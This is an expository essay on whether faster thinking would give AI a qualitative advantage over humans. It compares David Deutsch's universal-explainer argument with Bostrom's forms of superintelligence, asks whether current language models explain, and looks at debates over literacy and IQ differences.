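# Whether Much Faster Thinking Would Give AI a Qualitative Advantage over Humans

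## Universal explainers, faster minds and the question between them

Philosophers of mind and researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether much faster thinking would give AI a qualitative advantage over humans. The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. If so, an AI could surpass them only in knowledge, speed of thought and memory. Some critics answer that a large enough difference in speed would be as dangerous as a qualitative one. Others deny that human understanding is unlimited.

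Suppose two mathematicians with the same training and talent set out to prove the same theorem. One thinks at ordinary human speed and would need about 190 years, so she would have to hand the work on to her students, and they to theirs. The other thinks ten thousand times faster and would finish in a week. The slower mathematician could follow the finished proof line by line, but if the faster one kept it private, she would have the use of the theorem for nearly two centuries before anyone else did.

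### Range and rate

A mind's *range* is the set of things it could come to explain with unlimited time and memory. Its *rate* is how much of that range it covers per unit of calendar time. The two mathematicians have the same range, but their rates differ by a factor of ten thousand.

In the strict sense, a qualitative gap between two minds is a difference in what they can understand. The fast mathematician would have to be able to grasp some theorem that the slow one never could, even with unlimited paper and time. Some critics use the term more loosely, for a difference in speed too large to make up in practice. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the mathematicians and still disagree about whether the gap between them is qualitative.

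Suppose one machine counts through the whole numbers at one per second and another at ten thousand per second. The slow machine will eventually reach every number the fast one reaches, so they have the same range. But the fast machine is always ahead after the start, and its lead grows by 9,999 every second. A permanent lead is therefore not evidence of a wider range, because the slower party may never catch up even when the ranges are equal.

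The rate of discovery also depends on more than hardware speed. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that prehistoric people could already think but remained in near stasis for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures trained children out of every wish to do things differently. This is a conjecture about a period that left little evidence of what anyone thought. If it is right, people with the mental potential of modern humans once discovered almost nothing new over very long periods.

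### Explanations and universal explainers

Deutsch's claim about range specifically concerns explanations, by which he means accounts of what is there, how it works and why. Plenty of useful knowledge is non-explanatory. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch gives the example of a wolf that chases a rabbit through a forest and steers around trees it has never seen. He attributes this ability to a very sophisticated program in the wolf's genes and thinks it involves no creativity on the wolf's part. Speaking to Nautilus, he supposed that life probably had to evolve this non-explanatory knowledge before any being capable of explaining could exist.

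*Book Review*, a reader's summary of Deutsch's work, reports his view that a good explanation accounts for the observations while being hard to vary. The Greek myth of Persephone, which attributes winter to a goddess who must spend part of each year in the underworld, is easy to vary. A different goddess with a different reason for travelling would give the same winter, so the details of the story contribute nothing. The modern account, that the Earth's axis tilts relative to its orbit, is much harder to vary because changing the tilt would change the predicted seasons. Good explanations may also solve problems that their inventors did not have in mind. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of Deutsch's 2011 book of that name, quotes him as noting that the tilt theory began as an explanation of the sun's changing height over the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat and spinning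 bodies, it also explains the seasons.

A *universal explainer* is a mind that could, given enough time and memory, create or understand any explanation that any mind could. Such a mind can still be ignorant, slow or uninterested. In the Patel interview, Deutsch gives the example of his colleague Brett Hall, who has often said that he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch predicts that Hall never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it, even though nothing about his brain rules it out. On this view, a person's failures are weak evidence about what that person could understand, so the claim that people are universal explainers is hard to test by pointing to things they have not managed to learn.

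Deutsch reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for an artificial universal explainer. Many other writers apply it to any system that does most human intellectual work, even though such a system might not be able to explain everything.

### Computational universality

Part of Deutsch's case rests on *computational universality*, an older idea from computer science. A machine is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator that can only add is not universal, and it could not play chess however long it ran. Deutsch says that a computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. It does this by carrying out each of the other machine's instructions as a series of its own.

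Suppose an old desktop computer performs a million steps per second and a new one performs ten billion. Both run the same program, which lists prime numbers up to some very large limit and needs 36 trillion steps. The new computer finishes in an hour, and the old one prints the same list after about fourteen months. If the old computer runs short of memory, its owner can attach another disk.

Deutsch applies this to any intelligence anywhere. Naval (2024) interviewed him together with Hall in *The Deutsch Files II*, where Deutsch considered the suggestion that visitors from Alpha Centauri might bring better computers than ours. He said their machines could be faster and have more memory, but could not compute anything that ours cannot, unless quantum theory is wrong.

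Deutsch does qualify the word "any". Some problems need so many steps that no available machine will finish them, and he told Patel that many travelling salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. So even on his account, we can't infer from universality what a machine will have finished by a given date.

A universal computer is not automatically a universal explainer. The old desktop computer is computationally universal, but it explains nothing while it lists primes. Deutsch's case therefore has two parts, one about hardware, which determines whether a machine can run any program, and one about software, which determines whether it can explain anything. A person with a rule book and unlimited scrap paper could carry out the steps of any program without understanding what it was about, so the ability to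 compute does not establish the ability to understand without further argument.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on performance. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many general fields, and its third chapter distinguishes three ways a system might do so.

A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his description of an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual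 work in one working day. The fast mathematician is an example of a speed superintelligence.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population and the same communications technology. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, that planet has 700,000 of them at once. None of them is smarter or thinks faster than the scientists we know.

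A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom admits that this notion is murky, because nobody has met a mind smarter than the smartest humans. He compares us with elephants and whales, whose brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, yet which have no complex language and only a very limited ability to plan ahead. He infers that particular features of human brain architecture account for much of the difference. Similarly, congenital amusia leaves some otherwise normal people unable to recognise simple tunes, which suggests that a specific talent may need its own circuitry. If so, there might be talents that no human has, and a machine with one could gain as much from it as we gained from language.

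*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do *in practice*. This is a more modest claim than saying that humans could not do them even in principle. Bostrom grants in a note that, with unlimited memory and time, all three forms of superintelligence are computationally equivalent to one another and to an average human with enough scrap paper. He sets this equivalence aside because he cares about what a system can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time. Very few people would come up with general relativity, even though most could learn to execute a program by hand.

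### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their reach. *Direct reach* is what a system can do as it stands, and *indirect reach* is what it could do by first building something better.

He doubts that the forms can be definitively ranked by direct reach. Speed suits a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, while numbers suit work that people can divide up and check piece by piece. In a loose sense quality reaches furthest, since some problems may be impossible to divide and need new concepts before anyone can start. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one.

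Bostrom argues that all three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach. A speed superintelligence could devote thousands of subjective years to studying minds and then build one of higher quality. A quality superintelligence could design faster hardware, or organise copies of itself into a collective. In general, if system A can build system B, then A can indirectly bring about whatever B can. If each can build the other, they have the same indirect reach. Bostrom extends this to present-day humanity, assuming that we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. He adds, however, that any of the three forms could produce the other two sooner than we could produce the first one.

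Bostrom's view comes close to Deutsch's claim, since neither finds a final ceiling that separates humans from machines, but they differ in what they count as success. For Bostrom, a problem is within humans' indirect reach if they can build a machine that solves it, even if no human ever understands the solution. Deutsch requires that the slower mind itself be able to understand the explanation, with whatever extra speed and memory technology can give it. A teacher whose student proves a great theorem has helped bring the proof about, but may still be unable to follow it. One could therefore consistently accept everything Bostrom writes about indirect reach and still reject Deutsch's claim that humans are universal explainers.

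Deutsch and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions about risk. Deutsch calls it a fallacy to think that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. Bostrom expects machines to be overwhelmingly superior and to outclass even enhanced biological humans. For Bostrom, it matters a great deal who gets the improved technology first. If a machine gets it years before any human can use it, equal indirect reach gives humans little protection during those years.

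### Three separate questions

Deutsch holds that there is no limit to what humans can understand. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose view Deutsch disputes in the Patel interview, thinks some intelligence might comprehend things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond an ape. Patel raises the differences among humans, asking whether adults who cannot total a bank deposit slip could have devised the theory of quantum computing.

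Even if Deutsch is right about range, a large difference in speed might still matter, and Bostrom firmly believes it would. The writer Kevin Kelly is more sceptical. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's next chapter, Kelly expects that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon limit it. This disagreement does not depend on whether humans are universal explainers. The fast mathematician needs only time to think, but a chemist thinking at the same speed still has to wait for the reaction.

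How dangerous a fast mind would be depends on more than its speed and the range of what it can think about. Its goals matter, as does who else has comparable power. Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and proposes to reduce that danger by giving them full rights and membership of an open society. Bostrom sees no reason to assume that a very capable system would share human aims. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Bostrom on a different point, doubting that any single project could quickly come to match the capacity of the rest of the world.

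## The argument that humans and AI differ only in knowledge, speed and memory

Deutsch makes his case for equal range most fully in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and more briefly in his 2019 essay and in a 2022 interview with Patel. Put together, these give five premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
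2. Any limits that come from the brain's hardware are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. Technology can raise both to the level of any other mind.
4. No explanation needs special hardware, because a device that computes the same signals could replace any special part.
5. All thinkers create explanations in fundamentally the same way, and no explanation is out of reach for a mind that thinks in this way.
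6. So humans and AGIs have the same range.

The first four premises are about hardware. They are better supported than the fifth, which is about software, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth.

### The brain as a universal computer

Premise 1 is that a brain could do whatever a computer does, given enough time. A person working by hand at one step per second, without sleep, would need about 1.1 million years to produce the list of primes in the previous section. Deutsch's argument also depends on the converse, that a computer could do whatever a brain does.

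Conversely, Deutsch argues that a computer could do whatever a brain does. He bases this on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. A brain is a physical object, so a large enough computer could simulate one.

Patel asked Deutsch whether a computer smaller than the universe could simulate the whole universe. Deutsch said no, because it would never have enough memory or time, and because it would also have to simulate itself. He doesn't count this as a failure of universality. With more memory and time, the computer would get closer to a full simulation.

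Patel also suggested that the universe may contain only a finite amount of usable matter, which would limit the computation anyone could ever do. Deutsch guesses that there is no such limit, and notes that theories of cosmology change about once a decade. But if there is one, he says, it comes from the initial conditions of the universe and not from human hardware, so it would apply to an AGI too.

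Premise 3 is harder to accept in practice. Patel objected that human speed and memory may not be so easy to expand. But a claim about range requires only that the expansion be possible, however long it takes.

### The special-hardware argument

Rees could accept all of this and still hold that there are some truths humans can't understand. As Deutsch described the view to Patel, extraterrestrials might have hardware adapted to concepts that our brains can't hold, in which case no amount of extra speed or memory would give us those concepts. People sometimes argue similarly that an AGI could never love, because love depends on specialised parts of the human brain.

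Deutsch answers both cases by arguing that an artificial device could supply what the brain lacks. Suppose that love does depend on a particular part of the brain, and that someone was born without it. In other people, that part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals passed by neurons and through changes in the concentrations of chemicals. A device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. If surgeons fitted it, the rest of the brain would receive exactly what the natural part would have sent. Deutsch concludes that the person would then be able to love. By the same reasoning, a human with the right device could grasp whatever the extraterrestrials grasp.

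One could resist this by denying that a computer could reproduce what the special part does. That would mean rejecting Deutsch's principle about simulating physical processes, and Rees's comparison with apes gives no reason to do so. Someone might also object that the device would produce loving behaviour without any feeling. This objection is weaker when applied to explanation, because a person who can criticise a theory, derive its consequences and apply it to new problems has understood it in any sense that matters for the argument.

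### Where computational universality stops

The device in this example adds a particular program as well as speed and memory. Since the brain is universal, it could in principle run that program itself, only more slowly. The special-hardware argument therefore reduces a supposed difference in hardware to a difference in software, but it doesn't show that this difference is unimportant.

Deutsch told Patel that someone could probably give an ape a fully human intellect through intricate changes at the level of individual neurons. He thinks doing so would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. He guesses that the ape's smaller memory would not matter much, since people use only part of their own at any one time. During the interview, for example, he was not using his ability to play the piano.

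If this is right, ape hardware may be good enough for quantum mechanics, and apes fail to understand it because of the programs they run. Deutsch must then mean that people can reach any explanation by learning, starting from the programs they already have. If a creature's "range" also included everything it could understand after someone installed a different mind in its brain, apes would have the same range as humans, and the claim would be of little interest.

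Rees's suggestion can then be revised. Perhaps the extraterrestrials have ordinary hardware but a better program, and are to us as we are to apes. Computational universality can't rule this out, since a universal computer can run both good and bad programs, so Deutsch needs premise 5.

Deutsch takes the first half of that premise from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch illustrates this with early humans learning to make fire. A child watches an elder cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. She can't copy this behaviour reliably unless she guesses what each action is for, and she needs a way to correct herself, because most first guesses are wrong. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, which adjusts confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, is inadequate because it can only choose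 among the hypotheses the child already has. He concludes that every thinking entity, biological or artificial, must create explanations by creative guessing and criticism.

Two minds could both use this method and still differ in which explanations they can find. Suppose two programs both guess and test, but one can never guess some essential idea. It could run forever without finding the explanation that the other finds. Premise 5 therefore also requires that human guesses have no such limit. Deutsch writes that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, and that nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. This describes what he means by a universal explainer, but it doesn't establish that humans are universal explainers.

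Nobody knows how to write such a program either. *Are LLMs Creative?*, an essay on large language models (LLMs, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that power chatbots), presents the problem as a conflict. No program seems able to cover the full range of human creativity, yet if the brain is a computer, some program apparently does. Deutsch has at least a partial answer. He allows that an AGI might be completely deterministic, but its choices would still be hard to predict without running it, so he thinks a fixed program can be creative. This only removes an objection to the existence of creative programs and doesn't explain how they work.

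### The jump to universality

Deutsch thinks there is no limit to what humans can guess, mainly because of a pattern he calls the *jump to universality*. People improve a system step by step, often for a limited purpose, until one small change lets it cover everything in its domain. Number systems are one of his examples in *The Beginning of Infinity*.

The simplest way to record a number is to make one mark for each thing counted. Roman numerals are shorter, since an X replaces ten marks and an M replaces a thousand. But M is the largest basic symbol, so a scribe needs a thousand Ms to write one million, which is tallying in thousands. He could invent a symbol for a million, but he would have the same problem at a billion.

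The decimal system removes the problem with a single rule, that each digit counts for ten times as much as it would one place to the right. One million takes seven digits, and ten million takes eight. Ten symbols are enough to write every whole number, so the rule makes the system universal in one step rather than by degrees. The same methods of adding and multiplying work for numbers of any size.

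Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is similar. In the 2019 essay, he argues that thinking evolved for the narrow purpose of helping people preserve their culture by imitating their elders. During the long prehistoric stasis, they used it for almost nothing else. Yet the ability that let a child work out why her elders gathered dry kindling later let physicists work out quantum theory. Guessing and criticising are not specific to any subject, so it is hard to see why they would work for some explanations and permanently fail for others.

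The comparison has two weaknesses. First, we can state the rule that produced the jump in numerals and prove that it covers every whole number, but nobody can state the corresponding rule for minds. Second, Roman numerals can represent some numbers but not all. If minds were like number systems, we might expect to find creatures that can explain some things and not others, and humans might be among them.

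Patel pressed Deutsch on this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. It looks as if the cat has formed a theory about the handle and tested it. If cats have a limited form of creativity, Patel suggested, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied, as he did about the wolf, that an inborn program was enough, since a program for jumping onto branches might also work on handles. He added that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. People can do this, and they can also tell a story around a campfire about a wolf that nearly ate them. Deutsch regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as explaining, and no animal does it.

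These examples give good reason not to infer an ability to explain from clever behaviour, but they don't show that a mind couldn't have only part of that ability. Deutsch's view that a mind has it either fully or not at all is best understood as a conjecture, supported by the generality of guessing and criticism and by the lack of any clear example of a mind in between.

### Claims of impossibility

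Deutsch also has a general argument against the idea that some things are beyond human understanding, which is that each particular claim of insolubility turns out to be a bad explanation. When Patel asked what could falsify Deutsch's view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory, and that he has no proof of it.

The claim that nobody will ever simulate a human brain can't be refuted until someone builds a simulation or designs one that provably works. But Deutsch could just as well have claimed that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was about to recite a prearranged set of remarks. If any claim can be defended by pointing out that nobody has refuted it, the defence is worthless, so a person who calls something impossible should explain why.

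Mathematicians can sometimes show that a question cannot be settled. Deutsch's example is that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, which means roughly that no proof could settle them either way. Mathematicians know this from an argument whose steps they can check, rather than from a general feeling that it would be arrogant to expect to know everything.

Deutsch says that even then, the limit need not restrict what we understand. Suppose the laws of physics contained a function *f* whose values nobody could calculate. Physicists could still write *f*(*x*) in their equations and study the properties of *f*. They would lose some predictions, but they already can't predict many things, and they would still understand how the world works.

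The demand for an explanation counts against Rees, since his comparison with apes doesn't identify anything about humans that would limit what we can understand. But such a limit could exist even if no one has a good argument for it. A mind with a limit might also be unable to discover the reason for it, just as apes can't explain why quantum mechanics is too hard for them.

### Deutsch on current AI systems

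The conclusion that humans and AGIs have the same range applies only to AGIs in Deutsch's sense, and he has long denied that existing AI systems are early versions of them. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk introduced by Clifford Siskin, states his position most bluntly, saying that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that, as a computer program, an AI is the opposite of an AGI.

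The 2019 essay uses chess engines to explain why. A chess position has far too many possible continuations for any program to search them all. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to the branches likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but in the middle of a game it could decide to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or to give up chess and invent a new game. A chess engine can't consider these options, and that restriction makes it good at chess.

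Patel objected that newer systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, start out almost blank, and asked whether a similar system could learn from financial history and make a fortune. Deutsch thought it might find complicated trades, but that the value would come from the idea of the person who set it searching. He said most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone when almost everyone expected it to fail. He thought an AGI could have that idea but no lesser AI could.

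A trained system should be judged by what it can do, which can't be inferred from its fixed training goal alone. A narrow criterion can produce a mind with much wider abilities. On Deutsch's own account, natural selection favoured early humans for preserving cultural knowledge, and universal explainers were the result. Deutsch doesn't rule out the same outcome for machines, since he considers evolving AGIs in a virtual environment and objects to it on moral grounds.

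Deutsch publicly discussed a possible test for true AGI with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* reports that Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award when his host, Mathias Döpfner, connected Deutsch live from Oxford. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Altman suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity in just a few years. This is the problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity, which physicists have worked on for about a century. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes Altman imagining that a future GPT-8 had found the theory and could tell the story of how it did so. He asked whether this would convince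 Deutsch, and Deutsch agreed that it would.

His answer implies that a descendant of today's language models could convince him, so he has no objection in principle to silicon or to that line of development. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since no human has solved quantum gravity either, and a system that fails to solve it might still be an explainer.

According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, the system would have to explain why it picked this problem as well as how it reached its answer. Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning prompts into output. He still appears to think language models fall short. On 30 July 2026 he led a discussion on the limitations of the LLM paradigm in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation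 and Superintelligence* series.

Some of Deutsch's followers draw firmer conclusions. The essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments...* comes from someone who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, until Deutsch's work changed their mind. It argues that persons are universal explainers, whereas LLMs only remix what is in their training data. This plausibly describes some LLM output, but the claim that LLMs could never do more needs an argument. By Deutsch's own rule, anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, and "remixing" is too vague to do that, since humans also build new ideas out of old ones.

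### Whether these systems already explain

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models can't invent a cause that no existing text describes. In a position paper described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he distinguishes deduction, which derives conclusions from rules, from induction, which finds patterns in data, and abduction, which proposes a cause for something surprising. He grants that AI does well at deduction and induction, citing gold-level results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He also grants that language models can pick the best explanation from a list of known candidates, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease.

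Zahavy's example is general relativity. He says a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but would not have found those assumptions. AI systems learn from prediction errors, and Newton's physics produced almost none. The known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI would have done the same. Einstein instead imagined how it would feel to fall freely or to stand in an accelerating lift, and Zahavy infers that finding such assumptions depends on having a body.

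This thought experiment is open to challenge. Einstein did have an error to work with, because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which Einstein's special relativity forbids. A system that checked its theories against each other could have noticed the conflict without new data. Deutsch's special-hardware argument applies again to the body, since a computer could simulate physical sensations if they help. Zahavy's diagnosis may still be right about present language models, but it suggests they lack a component that engineers could add.

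The sociologist of science Harry Collins thinks the gap between humans and AI lies in social life. He wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* days after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many mathematicians criticised the claim. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned up the data. His example is BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s. It found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, but it didn't collect the observations or separate them from noise. Collins argues that scientists do this work as members of a community, which invents new language when it meets unforeseen problems. If he is right, the obstacle may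 depend partly on whether scientists admit AI systems to their communities, which has nothing to do with the systems' computing ability.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton comes closest to the opposite view. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he agrees that purely generative models don't make discoveries, because they produce variations but can't tell which ones are good. He thinks discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping what works. But he credits AlphaGo, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and the programming tool Claude Code, among others, with "true creativity and true discovery", because each has some way of evaluating its results.

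Sutton's process looks a lot like Popper's guessing and criticism, but they differ in where the standard of success comes from. In Sutton's examples, the standard is usually a fixed test, such as whether a game is won, a proof is valid or a program runs. Deutsch thinks that explainers also create and revise their own standards. Also, a discovery need not be an explanation. For instance, a correct prediction of a protein's shape doesn't explain why the protein folds that way.

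Programming offers better evidence that current systems can already explain things. Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice. A coding system reads the shop's software and guesses that the fault occurs when someone clicks "pay" again before the first payment has registered. It writes a test that clicks twice quickly, and the test reproduces the double charge. The first repair it tries fails, but it then finds one that works. The system has produced an account of what is there, how it works and why. The account is hard to vary, since most other causes would not have given the same test results.

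A follower of Deutsch could reply that the system has no motivation or story of its own, because the shopkeeper chose the problem. But a human programmer who gets the same task from her employer still explains the fault when she finds it. Choosing one's own problems may be essential to being a person, but it isn't part of the definition of an explanation. The better reply is that double charges are a familiar kind of fault, so the system may have applied an explanation from its training data without creating one. Answering this would require a case where the system explained something for which its training data offered no model, and critics can always dispute how new such a case is.

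The jump to universality makes that dispute more important. If explanatory ability is all or nothing, one clear case of an AI system creating a new explanation would be evidence that it can in principle explain anything, and Deutsch's claim of equal range would apply to it. But if the system could explain faults in software and never anything in biology, even with unlimited time and memory, it would be a partial explainer, and Deutsch would be wrong that none exist.

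If current systems don't explain anything, the claim of equal range doesn't cover them. Premise 5 would still imply that people could eventually understand any explanation that exists of the systems' results, but it wouldn't limit how well the systems perform. Collins notes that in closed spaces computers can make discoveries that humans can't, because we lack their endurance, speed and calculating power. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human player without explaining anything.

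## Objections to the claim that humans can explain anything

Deutsch's conclusion depends on human thinking having no limits of its own, whatever the hardware can do. Patel doubts this because people differ so widely in what they understand. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky doubt it because the human mind is a product of evolution, which may not have equipped it to grasp every truth. People with such a limit might also never notice it.

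### Differences between people

In his January 2022 essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel argued that the universal explainer hypothesis must be wrong because it can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are not. Bruce Nielson, a host of the podcast The Theory of Anything who takes Deutsch's ideas as his starting point, discussed the essay over two episodes. In *Computational and Explanatory Universality*, he criticises Patel's alternative, the "Hardware+Scaling" hypothesis, but credits Patel with admitting that it is problematic. A simple version, in which a bigger brain gives more intelligence, has trouble explaining elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than ours.

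Deutsch attributes the cleverness of animals to inborn programs, so the harder part of the objection concerns people. Patel told him in their interview that 21 to 24 percent of Americans fall into the lowest of the five levels of the National Adult Literacy Survey and can't find the expiry date on a driver's licence or total a bank deposit slip.

The percentage is about right. The survey was conducted in 1992, and its official report is *Adult Literacy in America* (Kirsch, Jungeblut and colleagues, 2002). An extract on the website Deceptive Patterns gives the figure as 21 to 23 percent, or 40 to 44 million of the country's 191 million adults. Interviewers questioned over 26,000 people, including some 1,100 prison inmates.

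Patel's description of what these adults can't do is less accurate. The National Center for Education Statistics defines a Level 1 reading task as finding one fact in a brief passage (*Literacy skills of adults, 16 years old and over, by selected characteristics*) and a Level 1 arithmetic task as performing one relatively simple operation. Finding an expiry date and totalling a deposit slip are therefore Level 1 tasks. Level 1 covers every score from 0 to 225, and includes both people who fail at such tasks and people who manage them but struggle with anything harder.

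The survey also measured literacy in English. Education Week (1993) reported that young adults scored 11 to 14 points lower than in a similar survey in 1985, partly because of immigration. The share of young Hispanic adults in the sample had risen from 7 to 15 percent, and many of them came from abroad and were still learning English. A physicist newly arrived from Mexico City might have scored at Level 1 despite knowing a good deal about quantum theory. But scores for young white adults also fell, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

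### Software and culture

Deutsch answered that if 24 percent of people can't read a driver's licence, the cause is definitely software. He allowed that hardware could be the cause if someone had brain damage or had used up all their memory or speed. But a high percentage is weak evidence for a software cause, since a physical defect can be very common. Short-sightedness, for example, affects a large share of people and is caused by the shape of the eye.

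Later surveys give his answer better support. NBC Philadelphia reported that the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. The official in charge of the survey called the change "substantial" because literacy is usually fairly stable. The Institute of Education Sciences found that the share with low numeracy rose from 29 to 34 percent over the same years. Immigration doesn't seem to explain the rise in low literacy. According to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025), the mix of native-born and foreign-born people in the low-scoring group was stable between 2012 and 2023, and so was the mix of languages. Changes in who agreed to take the test may account for some of the rise. But the inborn hardware of American adults can't have changed much in six years, so something else must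 be able to move many people across the line.

This still doesn't explain why one person scores lower than another in the same year. Literacy could work the same way as height, where the average can rise quickly when children eat better, even if most height differences within each generation are genetic.

Deutsch attributes individual differences to what people have learned and what they want. Some of his relatives had to migrate to a very alien place a couple of generations ago, and they quickly learned languages they had never before wanted to speak. He thinks adults who can't read a licence could learn to if they wanted to as much as his relatives did. He adds that language is only part of what they would need to understand quantum computing. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear rather than logic would first have to learn much of a civilisation's culture.

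Patel found it mysterious that people would choose low scores, low pay and undemanding jobs all at once. He thought it simpler to suppose they had less cognitive power. Deutsch replied that culture can link these outcomes. For example, a company could label each of its 5,000 doors in a different language, but it uses the one most educated people already read. Anyone who can't read it has trouble with every door, and an observer might mistake that one missing skill for a general weakness.

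This explains how a single gap in someone's knowledge could hold them back in many areas, but not how the gap arose. Children from the same culture, in the same classroom, who all want to learn still seem to learn at different speeds. In *IQ matters* (2025), the education writer Joanne Jacobs summarises the psychologist Russell Warne, who attributes only about ten percent of differences in learning outcomes in developed countries to schools and classrooms, and most of the rest to intelligence and family. Warne expects good schools to widen the gaps, because stronger students gain more from them. Not everyone accepts that intelligence tests measure a real capacity. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay argues that the field spent the twentieth century adjusting its definitions, measurements and explanations to fit one another.

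### The twin studies

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different adoptive families, often in different countries, have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on two different days. At that correlation, if one twin scores 30 points above average, the best guess for the other is 24 points above. He also cited a correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ, which would account for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. Deutsch didn't dispute either correlation, but Patel named no study for them, so they deserve less confidence than the literacy figures.

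If heritability estimates are roughly right, genes have a large influence on IQ, but the differences between people could still be in software rather than hardware. Deutsch pointed out that software can be genetic too. Such software is there from the beginning, but it may still change. Genes can also work through other people's reactions. Suppose two separated twins both inherit a good singing voice. Both families praise it, and both children join choirs and learn to read music. Their knowledge of music would be correlated, even though neither was born with any.

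Deutsch suggested that something similar happens with IQ. Perhaps it depends on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, though nobody has yet worked out what "well" means here. Adoptive parents might respond, without knowing it, to some aspect of appearance that twins share. Patel objected that parents in different families would all have to react reliably to a trait that researchers have never found. Deutsch replied that parents process a huge amount of information about their children and are unaware of most of it.

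His suggestion is possible, but it is a bad explanation by his own standard. Another age or feature would do just as well, so it is about as easy to vary as the myth of Persephone. Deutsch also said that correlations are everywhere, such as one between an actor's films and outbreaks of bird flu. That is a good reason to distrust a correlation that someone found by searching through thousands, but it has less force against a result that people had an obvious reason to look for. In a paper on experimental tests, Deutsch (2016) himself wrote that a testable theory must explain which variables would be confounding factors and which wouldn't, but he didn't do this for the twins.

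Patel's argument is also incomplete, because he didn't say which feature of some brains makes quantum computing easier to learn. Deutsch complained that the hardware theory explains the scores only in the sense that it might be true. Deutsch's own answer fits the evidence on literacy fairly well, since literacy changes with circumstances, but it fits the evidence on separated twins much less well if they resemble each other as closely as Patel said.

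### Equal range and equal talent

Hall, Deutsch's colleague, makes a stronger claim than Deutsch's argument requires. According to *Universality and IQ*, the first of Nielson's two episodes, Hall argues that universality makes everyone equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn, and that people differ only in how much interest they take in the knowledge society happens to value. The episode's notes raise the question of whether an experiment showing that some people learn faster would refute universality, or whether Hall's claims don't follow from universality at all.

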